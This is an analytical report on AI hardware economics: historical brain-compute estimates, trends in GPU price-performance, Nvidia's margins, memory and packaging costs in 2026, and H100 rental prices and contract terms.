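Bostrom used the price and speed trends to forecast when computers would match the brain. His high estimate multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, for about 10^17 operations a second. His low estimate, 10^14, comes from Moravec, who estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about six doublings short of the low estimate and sixteen short of the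 high one. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024.

The hardware arrived when Bostrom had predicted. In October 2005, he added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. A hundred H100s have a combined peak of 10^17 operations a second at 16 bits, which matches the high estimate, and they rented for $235 an hour in March 2026.

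Passing the low estimate had little visible effect on AI. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in 2005 and no major one by 2008. He had never thought hardware was enough, and had guessed that neuroscience would supply the missing principles by about 2012. His estimates, like Turchin's, cover running a mind but not training it. At its record speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 38 years to do the calculations that trained GPT-3.

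Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, turned such estimates into hourly costs. She converted Moravec's figure from instructions per second to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and multiplied it by a price of about $10^-13 per hour for each FLOP/s. The result was $3 an hour, less than almost any worker in a rich country earns. She wrote that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so at least one of the two assumptions was wrong.

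Other estimates of the brain's computing power gave very different prices. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 operations a second came to $1,000 an hour, and three estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom ranged from $100,000 to $1 trillion an hour. Grace assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years, which would bring the cheapest of those three, at 10^18 FLOP/s, down to $100 an hour by 2027. At March 2026 rental prices for H100s, it cost $2,350 an hour, about thirteen times what her assumption implies for that month.

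Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, offer a reason why cheap hardware on its own achieves so little. They found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing doubled about every two. In their model, research output depends on computing power K and the number of researchers L:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

A stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponent of 0.2 is the share of research organisations' income that does not go to wages, and it was not adjusted to fit the AI data. Doubling the computing power raises output by 2^0.2, or about 15%. If the number of researchers stays the same, output takes five doublings of computing, or ten years, to double. Papers and patents are crude measures of progress, and the paper's own index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.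 The paper suggests that AI's share of all computing was growing, which its model leaves out.

### Checking the price from 2015 to 2026

Comparing Grace's price with the price of AI chips provides a check on the long-run trend. Grace's price comes from AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*, where the cheapest combinations of processors cost about $3 per 10^9 FLOP/s. Spread over three years, that is $1.1 × 10^-13 per FLOP/s-hour, or roughly $10^-13. An H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s costs $2.35 × 10^-15 per FLOP/s-hour. The price therefore fell 43-fold between April 2015 and March 2026, halving about every two years.

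The result changes considerably with the basis of comparison:

| H100 figure compared with 2015 | Fall in price | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 43-fold | 2.0 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits, after inflation | nearly 60-fold | 1.9 |
| 16 bits at 40% utilization | 17-fold | 2.7 |
| Peak speed at 32 bits | 3-fold | 7.2 |

Inflation has the smallest effect on this comparison. US consumer prices rose by more than a third in those eleven years, so the unadjusted figures slightly understate the fall. The number format has the largest effect, because the 2015 speeds come from measured benchmarks that use 64-bit numbers, while the H100's headline speed is a theoretical peak at 16 bits. Most of the 43-fold gain came from shorter numbers and circuits built for AI, which cut the cost of training neural networks but not of running programs that need high precision.

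The 2015 price is also doubtful. AI Impacts later warned that other records show prices below $1 per 10^9 FLOP/s since 2008. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* gives $3.4 × 10^-15 per FLOP/s-hour for a GPU in 2017, only 1.4 times the H100's rent in 2026. Prices cannot plausibly have fallen 29-fold between 2015 and 2017, so the two AI Impacts figures must measure different things.

Both are also purchase prices that exclude electricity, so they are not strictly comparable with a rent. In 2015, renting computing power in the cloud cost 50 to 100 times as much as buying GPUs, according to AI Impacts, though the rented machines had ordinary processors. The H100's rent is about 2,500 times lower than the cheaper of those cloud prices. The longer records are consistent with a halving every two years, but this comparison is too loose to confirm it.

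### When waiting beats starting

If computers improve quickly enough, someone with a long calculation can finish sooner by waiting to start it on a faster machine. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked this out in a lighthearted December 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*.

Suppose that a job would take time T on the best machine the budget can buy today, and that the speed available for that budget doubles every d. After a delay of s, a new machine is 2^(s/d) times as fast, so the time from now until the job is done is

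total time = s + T × 2^(−s/d)

A longer delay increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to s equal to zero gives the best delay:

s = (d / ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2 / d)

Waiting saves time only if T, the job's length on today's machine, is greater than d / ln 2, where d is the time machines take to double in speed. For d = 18 months the threshold is 26 months, and anyone with a shorter job should start at once. With a longer job, the buyer should wait until a new machine could finish it in 26 months. For example, a buyer with a 41.2-month job should wait a year and then run it in 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than by starting at once.

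If the doubling time is 1.7 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, the threshold rises to 2.45 years, or just over 29 months. The best delay for the 41.2-month job drops to about ten months and saves less than two months.

Scientists took the idea seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an account of modelling stars on a purpose-built parallel computer, cites the 26-month rule after noting that processor speeds had quadrupled soon after the machine was finished. *Simulations* (2012) contains a similar calculation, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

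The rule assumes that the buyer makes one purchase and cannot add machines later. A renter can spread the job over more chips, and has to wait only if money is short or no adequate machine is available. Even the largest AI training runs take months, which is well below the threshold.

An owner whose fixed budget buys only a hundred H100s would need 79 years to do 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the owner could finish in 11 years by waiting 8.5 years and then spending the same budget on new machines, which is the fastest plan. If price-performance doubled only every four years, as AI Impacts estimates it did for the cheapest hardware in the 2010s, the fastest plan would take 21 years, including the wait.

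## How fast are AI chips getting cheaper, and what could slow the fall?

Most estimates of growth in AI chips' performance per dollar are between 30% and 50% a year. The price trend for ordinary processors is a poor guide to this rate, because chipmakers now design their most expensive products around neural networks. Much of the growth for AI chips came from changes that chipmakers can make only once, and in 2026 a memory shortage began to raise the price of new systems.

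### The average chip sold since 2023

The 49% a year used so far comes from a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

where performance is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that takes half of all spending therefore counts for half of the result, and a bargain that few people buy hardly counts.

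The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, in 2025 dollars. A trend line through the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That interval corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

The growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went on H100s, whose price fell slowly. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for export to China, held the average down further because it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Growth then jumped to roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly four-fifths a year later.

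So the 49% depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The switch to Blackwell is nearly complete, so the average can't rise much further until the next generation, Rubin, sells in volume.

Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value than Nvidia's in these data partly because their prices are only what the two companies pay to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. On these prices, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times, against 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts Nvidia's margin on the B200, the GPU in GB200 systems, at about 80%. At production cost, the chip would offer five times as much performance per dollar,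 which would raise the GB200 from 1.8 times the H100's figure to about 9 times, well ahead of the TPU. For the A100, H100, GB200 and GB300 alone, performance per dollar grew about 46% a year between the first and last quarters.

Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips released about nine years apart. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which again works out to an improvement of 49% a year.

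Some of this gain is available only to programs that use 4-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bits cancels the advantage of a shorter format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. On the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, 4-bit arithmetic runs about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The 200-fold gain is consistent with the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gain over the P100 is nearer 120-fold, or just over 20-fold per dollar, and the annual growth is 41%. The quarterly average has the same problem, because GB300s accounted for more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Counting them at their 8-bit speed lowers growth between the first and last quarters from 40% a year to about 30%.

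### GPUs since 2006

A 2022 study by Epoch AI covers a longer period. It compares the 32-bit speed per dollar of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, most of them not designed for AI. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and at least one used only nine chips.

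For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years. The interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years is too wide to show that these chips improved faster than GPUs in general, and Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had simply started buying better ones. For the GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, so they improved more slowly than the typical GPU. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year.

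Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, including the Flamm who measured Moore's law, studied only Nvidia's data center GPUs. They collected data on 102 models released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic, both across all the models and across only the fastest model of each year.

| Characteristic | Growth a year, all models | Growth a year, fastest models |
|---|---|---|
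| Peak speed at 16 bits | 62% | 69% |
| Peak speed at 32 bits | 51% | 58% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Power | 5% | 9% |
| Launch price | 15% | 23% |

Across all chip models, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling every two years, and 32-bit speed per dollar grew 31% a year. Growth was two or three percentage points lower for the fastest models, because their prices rose more steeply. Nvidia usually gives no official price for these chips, so the prices come from online databases and other websites. About a third of the models were left out of the per-dollar trends because no price could be found.

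Memory improved much more slowly. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, grew only 8% a year per dollar of chip price, and memory capacity per dollar grew 9%. The amount of arithmetic a buyer could get for the same money doubled every two years, while bandwidth took about nine years to double. Running a language model often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, so its cost may have fallen much more slowly than the cost of arithmetic.

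### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about how to count tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers, which Nvidia added alongside its general-purpose circuits in 2017. In datasets published in 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI tracked the two kinds of circuit separately and found that speed per dollar grew 30% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the tensor cores' speed for any chip that has them, so their trend includes the jump in speed from general-purpose circuits to tensor cores. It also includes a jump in 2016, when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, because they use the 32-bit speed for older chips.

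Their method is closer to what AI developers experienced, because developers moved their work onto the new circuits. The separate trends are probably the better guide for a forecast, since the jump will not happen again.

Some of the estimates disagree less than they appear to. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew 31% a year at 32 bits. They contrast their results with those of the economist Martin Baily and his co-authors, who found that the price of a given speed fell 24% a year, but that is equivalent to speed per dollar growing 32% a year. The match is partly a coincidence, because Baily's team included gaming and laptop GPUs and left out tensor cores.

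Inflation explains about four more points, because Del Sozzo and colleagues use the prices of the day.

All these rates apply to buyers who can choose freely. Under the US export rules in force for most of 2025, the H20 was among the best Nvidia chips that China could buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offered 5.2 times as much performance per dollar as the H20. In December 2025 the US government agreed, in return for 25% of the revenue, to let Nvidia export the H200, which cut the gap to 2.6 times.

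### Where the gains came from

In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in chip speed over eight years, from 19 teraFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, a technique that skips half the multiplications. The thousandfold figure is therefore a poor measure of the trend, but it is still a useful example because it includes nearly every source of improvement.

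The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. The B200 has 208 billion on about 1,600. From these numbers, the gain divides as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon in each package | 2.6 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor each second | 9.7 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

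Extra transistors account for a factor of about 14. The last three rows multiply to 77, and those gains will be hard to repeat.

Most of the 9.7 comes from tensor cores, but it also includes any change in clock speed. The first tensor cores multiplied four-by-four grids of numbers, doing 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Later ones handle larger grids. Nvidia has also freed space on its chips by cutting back the circuits for 64-bit numbers, which are needed for scientific work but not for AI. The B300 has so few of these circuits left that cutting more would free little space. Rivals have copied tensor cores. In 2017 Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit calculations, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster.

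Designers can halve the length of 4-bit numbers only twice before they reach a single bit, and training very large models at 4 bits is still risky. Ordinary training has never been able to use sparsity.

Chipmakers can still shrink transistors, but more slowly than before. A 5.2-fold increase in transistor density over eight years is a doubling every 3.4 years, compared with every two years under Moore's law. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one die (a single piece of silicon), while the B200 has two dies of about the same size with 104 billion each, so density rose by only about 30% between the two generations. At 16 bits, the B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and the second die accounts for most of the gain.

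Putting more silicon into a package makes the package faster without making the silicon cheaper. A buyer who pays twice as much for two dies gets no more computing power per dollar, unless fast links between the dies raise utilization. Each B200 die is already close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print, so further growth means more dies per package. A package that fails its test is expensive because the manufacturer loses all the dies and memory inside. Epoch AI assumes in its method notes on the B200 that between 65% and 95% of packages pass.

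### How much is Nvidia's margin?

The cost of making an AI chip is only a small part of the price buyers pay. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, quoted by Tom's Hardware, estimated that an H100 costs about $3,100 to produce. Nvidia's partners sold it for $30,000 to $40,000 in 2023, when a shortage of packaging capacity limited supply. The table compares the H100 with the B200, using Epoch AI's production cost for the B200 and the selling price that an 80% margin implies.

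| | H100 (2023) | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $3,100 | $6,400 |
| Selling price | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits, in teraFLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 |
| Production cost per teraFLOP/s | $3.13 | $2.56 |
| Selling price per teraFLOP/s | $30.33 | $12.80 |

The price of each teraFLOP/s fell 58%, but the cost of producing it fell only 18%. Most of the drop in price came from a smaller markup, which went from nearly ten times the production cost to five times. These estimates are rough. Raymond James' estimate that a B200 costs $6,000 to produce would make the fall in production cost 23%. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* puts the H100's margin at more than 85%, and a margin of exactly 85% would mean a markup of only 6.7 times. Even so, lower production costs can't explain most of the drop in price.

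The markup can shrink only so much further. If Nvidia sold the B200 at production cost, performance per dollar would rise fivefold, which equals four years of growth at 49% a year. Nvidia would not go that far, since it also has to recover development costs, which Huang put at more than $10 billion for its recent designs. Competition could push prices part of the way down, but AMD's faster hardware has not done so, partly because so much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips.

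Because Nvidia's markup is so large, the cost of transistors also affects chip prices less than the history of Moore's law suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's two dies account for less than 15% of its production cost, or under $960. At that cost, a dollar buys more than 200 million transistors. If the cost of the dies doubled and Nvidia passed on only that increase, the chip would cost about 3% more.

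### Memory and packaging

The most expensive part of an AI chip is now its memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, at about $15 a gigabyte, or $2,900 in total. Packaging costs another $1,100. Across all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor dies' share stayed at 13% to 14%.

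Packaging was the first serious bottleneck. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't provide enough connections. Capacity for this packaging was tightest in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. Epoch AI's study of supply constraints estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both this packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. AI companies can get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. There are few other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM, so the supply available to AI companies grows only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

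Memory became the bigger problem in 2026. HBM is made of DRAM, the memory used in computers and phones, and the whole DRAM market ran short. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives estimates from the market-research firm TrendForce that contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Together these would triple the price in nine months, after six decades of mostly falling memory prices.

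Forecasters expect the rise in DRAM prices to slow but not reverse. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports quarterly predictions for 2027 that add up to a further increase of 8% to 31%. Manufacturers are also restricting shipments. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less for two or three quarters.

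HBM prices follow with a delay because buyers sign long contracts. HBM4, the version that Rubin chips use, cost about $16.60 a gigabyte in June 2026. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts $24 to $44 a gigabyte, and the research firm Bernstein forecasts about $53. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, attributes the expected increase to demand for Rubin, higher production costs and long-term agreements that tie up DRAM capacity.

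TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives a more drastic forecast, in which memory and storage chips take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the companies' total capital spending grows by half. That would leave about 9% less in 2027 than in 2026 for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with the boom in AI construction, and the forecast may assume that higher prices won't lead anyone to buy less memory.

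### What Rubin systems cost

Nvidia sells its newest chips mainly in racks, cabinets that hold 72 linked GPUs. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, reports a June 2026 estimate by Bernstein that a Rubin rack costs about $9.1 million. The GPUs account for $3.96 million, at $55,000 each, and memory and storage for about $3.2 million. HBM4 alone costs $1.09 million at the price Bernstein expects in 2027, compared with about $340,000 at the June 2026 price. The forecast increase adds 9% to the cost of the rack.

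Whether Rubin keeps up the earlier pace depends mostly on what buyers pay. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell one at 8 bits. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) gives analysts' prices of about $4 million for a rack of Blackwell Ultra chips, the GB300's family, and $6 million to $9 million for a Rubin rack. Speed per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5 if the Rubin rack sells for $9.1 million, and 2.3 if it sells for $6 million. GB300s began selling in 2025, and Bernstein expects large shipments of Rubin in 2027. If the gap is two years, speed per dollar grows by about 24% a year at the higher price and 53% at the lower. To match the earlier pace of 49% a year, a Rubin rack would have to cost about $6.3 million.

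Recent news supports the higher price. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the companies that assemble Nvidia's servers told large customers that many systems would cost over 15% more from early 2027. The increases apply to both Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia has passed on the cost of the memory, although its gross margin of about 75% across all its products would have allowed it to absorb that cost.

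Nvidia is also reportedly using less memory. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) cites an estimate by the broker GF Securities that smaller memory capacity could cut the related costs of a Rubin rack by nearly half. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) says the later Rubin Ultra may use stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve, which would mean a third less memory if each chip holds the same amount. Less memory improves peak speed per dollar, but a large model may then need more GPUs to hold it, which would reduce the buyer's savings.

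But memory explains only part of the new prices. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, estimates that the HBM in a Rubin Ultra rack costs $1.5 million, or 7% of the total. At that price, the rack would have to be more than five times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack to offer the same speed per dollar.

Nvidia claims a much bigger improvement for Rubin than any of these numbers show. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company puts the cost of a million tokens at about a tenth of the cost on a GB200 rack. That figure comes from the seller. It is also for running models, where memory, links and number formats can matter more than peak speed, so it does not mean that a training run will cost a tenth as much.

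### Energy and the ultimate ceiling

Electricity is still a small part of the cost. For a Rubin data center that draws one gigawatt, Bernstein estimates depreciation at $7.9 billion a year and electricity at $1.3 billion, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Electricity isn't catching up with chip costs either. In the fastest Nvidia models, 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, faster than speed per dollar. Power matters more because it limits how many chips a company can run. A company that can get only one gigawatt will pay extra for the chips that do the most computing with it, which helps Nvidia keep its prices high.

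In the long run, energy efficiency may set a ceiling on price-performance. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, assumes a maximum of 10^23 FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware, 100,000 times the 10^18 of an H100. The derivation has three steps:

1. Processors built with the current type of transistor could at best do about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule of energy, at 4 bits.
2. If electricity fell from 10 cents a kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules, and therefore about 10^24 operations.
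3. Spread over hardware that lasts ten years, that is 10^23 operations a year.

The calculation leaves out the price of the hardware. It holds only if a processor costs no more than the electricity it uses in ten years, and today's processors cost far more. An H100 at full power uses about $6,000 of electricity in a decade, a fifth of its 2023 price.

The comparison with the H100 is also uneven, because the H100's 10^18 is for 16-bit numbers. *GATE* puts the energy limit for 16-bit operations at about 3 × 10^14 per joule. With that limit and electricity at 10 cents, the same steps give a ceiling of about 10^21, only a thousand times the H100's level. This is the bottom of *GATE*'s range of 10^21 to 10^25.

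Energy efficiency could stop improving sooner than these ceilings suggest. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits. The estimated limit is about 210 times higher, though it is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. If efficiency improved 55% a year, chips would reach the estimated limit about 12 years after the H100's release, in the mid-2030s. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt the recent rates will last even that long, because so many of the gains came from short-term measures such as lower precision and additional dies.

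In *GATE*, progress slows gradually as it approaches the ceiling:

growth = underlying growth × (log ceiling − log current level) / (log ceiling − log starting level)

Each tenfold gain takes away a fifth of the original growth rate if the ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level, and a third if it is 1,000 times. *GATE* starts with growth of 27.5% a year and has it depend on research spending. If the underlying rate instead stayed at 49%, the first tenfold gain would take 5.8 years with no ceiling, 6.4 with the higher ceiling and 7.0 with the lower one. A hundredfold gain would take 11.5, 14.7 and 19 years in the same three cases. For a project that plans to wait less than a decade, the price of memory and Nvidia's markup are likely to matter more than the physical limit.

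## What does it cost to rent AI hardware, and when is renting cheaper than buying?

Developers who rent chips pay the market price. In late November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour. Customers on one-year contracts paid about the same in early 2023, soon after the chip came out, but the price fell by almost half by October 2025 and then rose again. Renting still costs less than buying for a short job. However, providers lease most large clusters only on long contracts, so a developer who needs a month of computing may have to pay for a year.

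### A thousand machines for one hour

The best-known version of the economic argument for renting comes from *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), in which computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that 1,000 cloud servers for one hour cost no more than one server for 1,000 hours. According to Berkeley Lab, they considered this lack of a premium for large scale unprecedented in the history of information technology.

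Cloud companies can offer this because many customers share the same machines. Suppose that owning a machine costs c for every hour of the year, whether or not it is working. An owner who uses it for a share u of those hours pays c/u for each useful hour. If the rent is r, renting is cheaper when

u < c / r

If hardware costs 1c an hour to own, whether or not it is used, a firm that needs its cluster a quarter of the time pays 4c per hour of use. A provider whose customers are busy at different times might keep its machines rented 80% of the time, which brings its cost to 1.25c per rented hour. It could add a 50% markup and charge about 1.9c, less than half of what the firm pays by owning.

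The markup also covers the provider's risks. Customers may leave, and newer chips may make the old ones less valuable before the provider has recovered their cost. A provider that rents out hardware by the hour bears all of that risk, while a customer who signs a three-year contract takes on much of it and expects a lower price in return.

For AI training, the argument holds only under two further conditions. The provider must have 1,000 idle machines when the customer wants them, which is unlikely if every customer is busy at once. The machines must also have fast links to one another, so 1,000 GPUs scattered across a data center are a poor substitute for a 1,000-GPU cluster. GPUs that are training one model exchange results constantly, whereas many of the jobs that suited the cloud in 2009 divided into pieces that ran separately.

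### What a renter can order

Customers who rent on demand pay by the hour and can stop at any time. *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, from the provider Massed Compute, lists a one-hour minimum, a setup time of about 90 seconds, and a price of $0.43 an hour for the cheapest GPU. A physical server reserved for one customer takes one to three days to set up. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity is often what remains after longer contracts. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the GPUs sell out before the price goes up.

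Interruptible rentals, also called spot instances, are usually discounted because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. They suit small experiments that can save their progress and restart, but they are risky for large training runs, where losing a few GPUs can stop all the others. The discount can also disappear. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for an interruptible B200.

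Reserved contracts run from about three months to three years. Most large neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) want at least one year and prefer two or three. Customers typically pay 25% in advance, even on a three-month contract. Young AI companies and smaller laboratories mostly rent this way.

The largest developers rent whole clusters for four or five years. These deals start at around 50 megawatts of power, enough for about 24,000 GB300s, and the customer often chooses the storage and networking. The provider can use the signed contract to get a bank loan to build the cluster. The bank takes little risk, especially if a large cloud company signs the contract and then rents the machines to the developer.

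A developer can build a small prototype on GPUs rented on demand, but a large training run needs a reserved cluster with fast networking. Minimum rental sizes vary. In early 2026, some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting single servers of eight GPUs, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

For seed-then-rent, the minimum rental term is a bigger problem than the minimum size. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s and costs $1.6 million at $2.35 an hour per GPU. If the provider requires a one-year contract, the bill is $20.6 million. The 25% due in advance is $5.1 million, about three times the cost of the run.

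The developer can recover some of this by subletting. SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided up their clusters and leased out the parts, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes the same practice in December 2026. If the developer uses the 1,000 H100s for one month and sublets them for the other eleven at $2.00 an hour, the month costs about $4.5 million after the sublet income. Subletting at the full $2.35 would cut that to $1.7 million, but a developer who needs a tenant quickly will rarely get the full price.

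Another way to avoid waste, at no extra cost, is to rent fewer GPUs and use them for the whole term. About 80 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in a year, and about 7,900 can do 10^26. But the developer then has to wait a year for the result, and loses the speed that made renting attractive.

Some large AI companies rent on shorter terms. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that SpaceX leases GPUs to Anthropic, Google and others on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. This lets a customer stop renting soon after a training run ends, but SpaceX can also take the chips back before a longer run is complete.

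### H100 rents since 2023

Most spending on GPU rental is under private contracts, so the prices on providers' websites are a weak guide to what customers pay. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes an H100 price history. Its contract prices come from a survey of more than 100 market participants, and the ranges cover the middle half of the answers. The composite index combines the survey with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, giving extra weight to the largest clouds.

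| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | – | $6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
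| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The contract price fell 44% from the middle of its range in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or 21% a year. It then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35, while the composite index hardly moved. SemiAnalysis explains that posted prices often change only after contract prices do, so a developer watching public price lists in early 2026 would have missed most of the increase.

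In the spring of 2025, renting GPUs on demand cost about 40% more per hour than renting them on a one-year contract. On-demand rental was still cheaper for anyone who needed the GPUs for less than eight and a half months, and a three-month run cost about a third as much as a full-year contract. That option disappeared in February 2026, when on-demand H100s sold out.

Later prices come from other sources and are not strictly comparable. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives Massed Compute's list price for an H100 as $2.73 an hour on 8 October. A week later the index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74, up 4.6% from a month earlier, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November.

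At $2.95 and 40% utilization, 10^24 FLOP costs $2.05 million, up from $1.18 million at the October 2025 price. A developer who postponed a run by a year to save money would have paid about 70% more, unless better methods had meanwhile reduced the operations the run needed.

### The shortage of 2026

Demand for rented GPUs grew quickly at the start of the year, which SemiAnalysis attributes mainly to image and video generation, open-weight models, and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks and use many tokens). Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. Many customers were renting chips to run models rather than train them, so anyone planning a training run had to compete with companies that were already earning money from each GPU.

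Supply could not increase in time. As memory became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. By March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. In September *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of GPU clouds, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero."

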